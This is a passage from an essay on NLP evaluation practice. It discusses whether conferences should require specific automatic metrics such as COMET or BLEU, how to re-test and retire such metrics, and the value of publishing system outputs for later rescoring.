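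One objection to standard protocols is that they can keep outdated metrics in use, which is the problem they are meant to solve. If conferences had required COMET in 2022, every translation paper in 2025 would have had to report a metric that no longer beat BLEU. Authors would also find a requirement harder to abandon than a habit, because they risk rejection if they ignore it.

The usual answer is to re-test metrics on a schedule. Conferences could require a metric that did well in the latest public test for the task and language, rather than naming a specific one. The first question from Marie and colleagues is already close to this. A recommendation can also state when it should be replaced. Gehrmann and colleagues advised summarisation researchers to use a learned metric like BLEURT alongside one based on entailment or question answering, but only until reliable reference-free metrics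 became available.

Re-testing metrics changes practice only if researchers act on the results. Yang and colleagues (2026) cited the WMT25 findings, in which COMET did worse than BLEU, but still recommended COMET as a main metric for translation. If evaluation specialists can fall behind the evidence, other researchers are probably further behind. A conference could reduce the delay by publishing a short list of suitable metrics after each year's test, with an expiry date.

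Changing the recommended metric every year would make results harder to compare over time. A test's ranking of metrics can also change with the texts or languages the organisers choose, so a small difference in one year isn't enough reason to stop recommending a metric. Such a rule would also give authors no guidance on tasks that have no public test.

Publishing system outputs would solve much of the comparison problem, because later researchers could score them with whichever metric was best at the time. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* recommends publishing them for the same reason. A conference could require this without choosing a metric. The files are usually small, but authors would need an exemption for private material such as medical notes.
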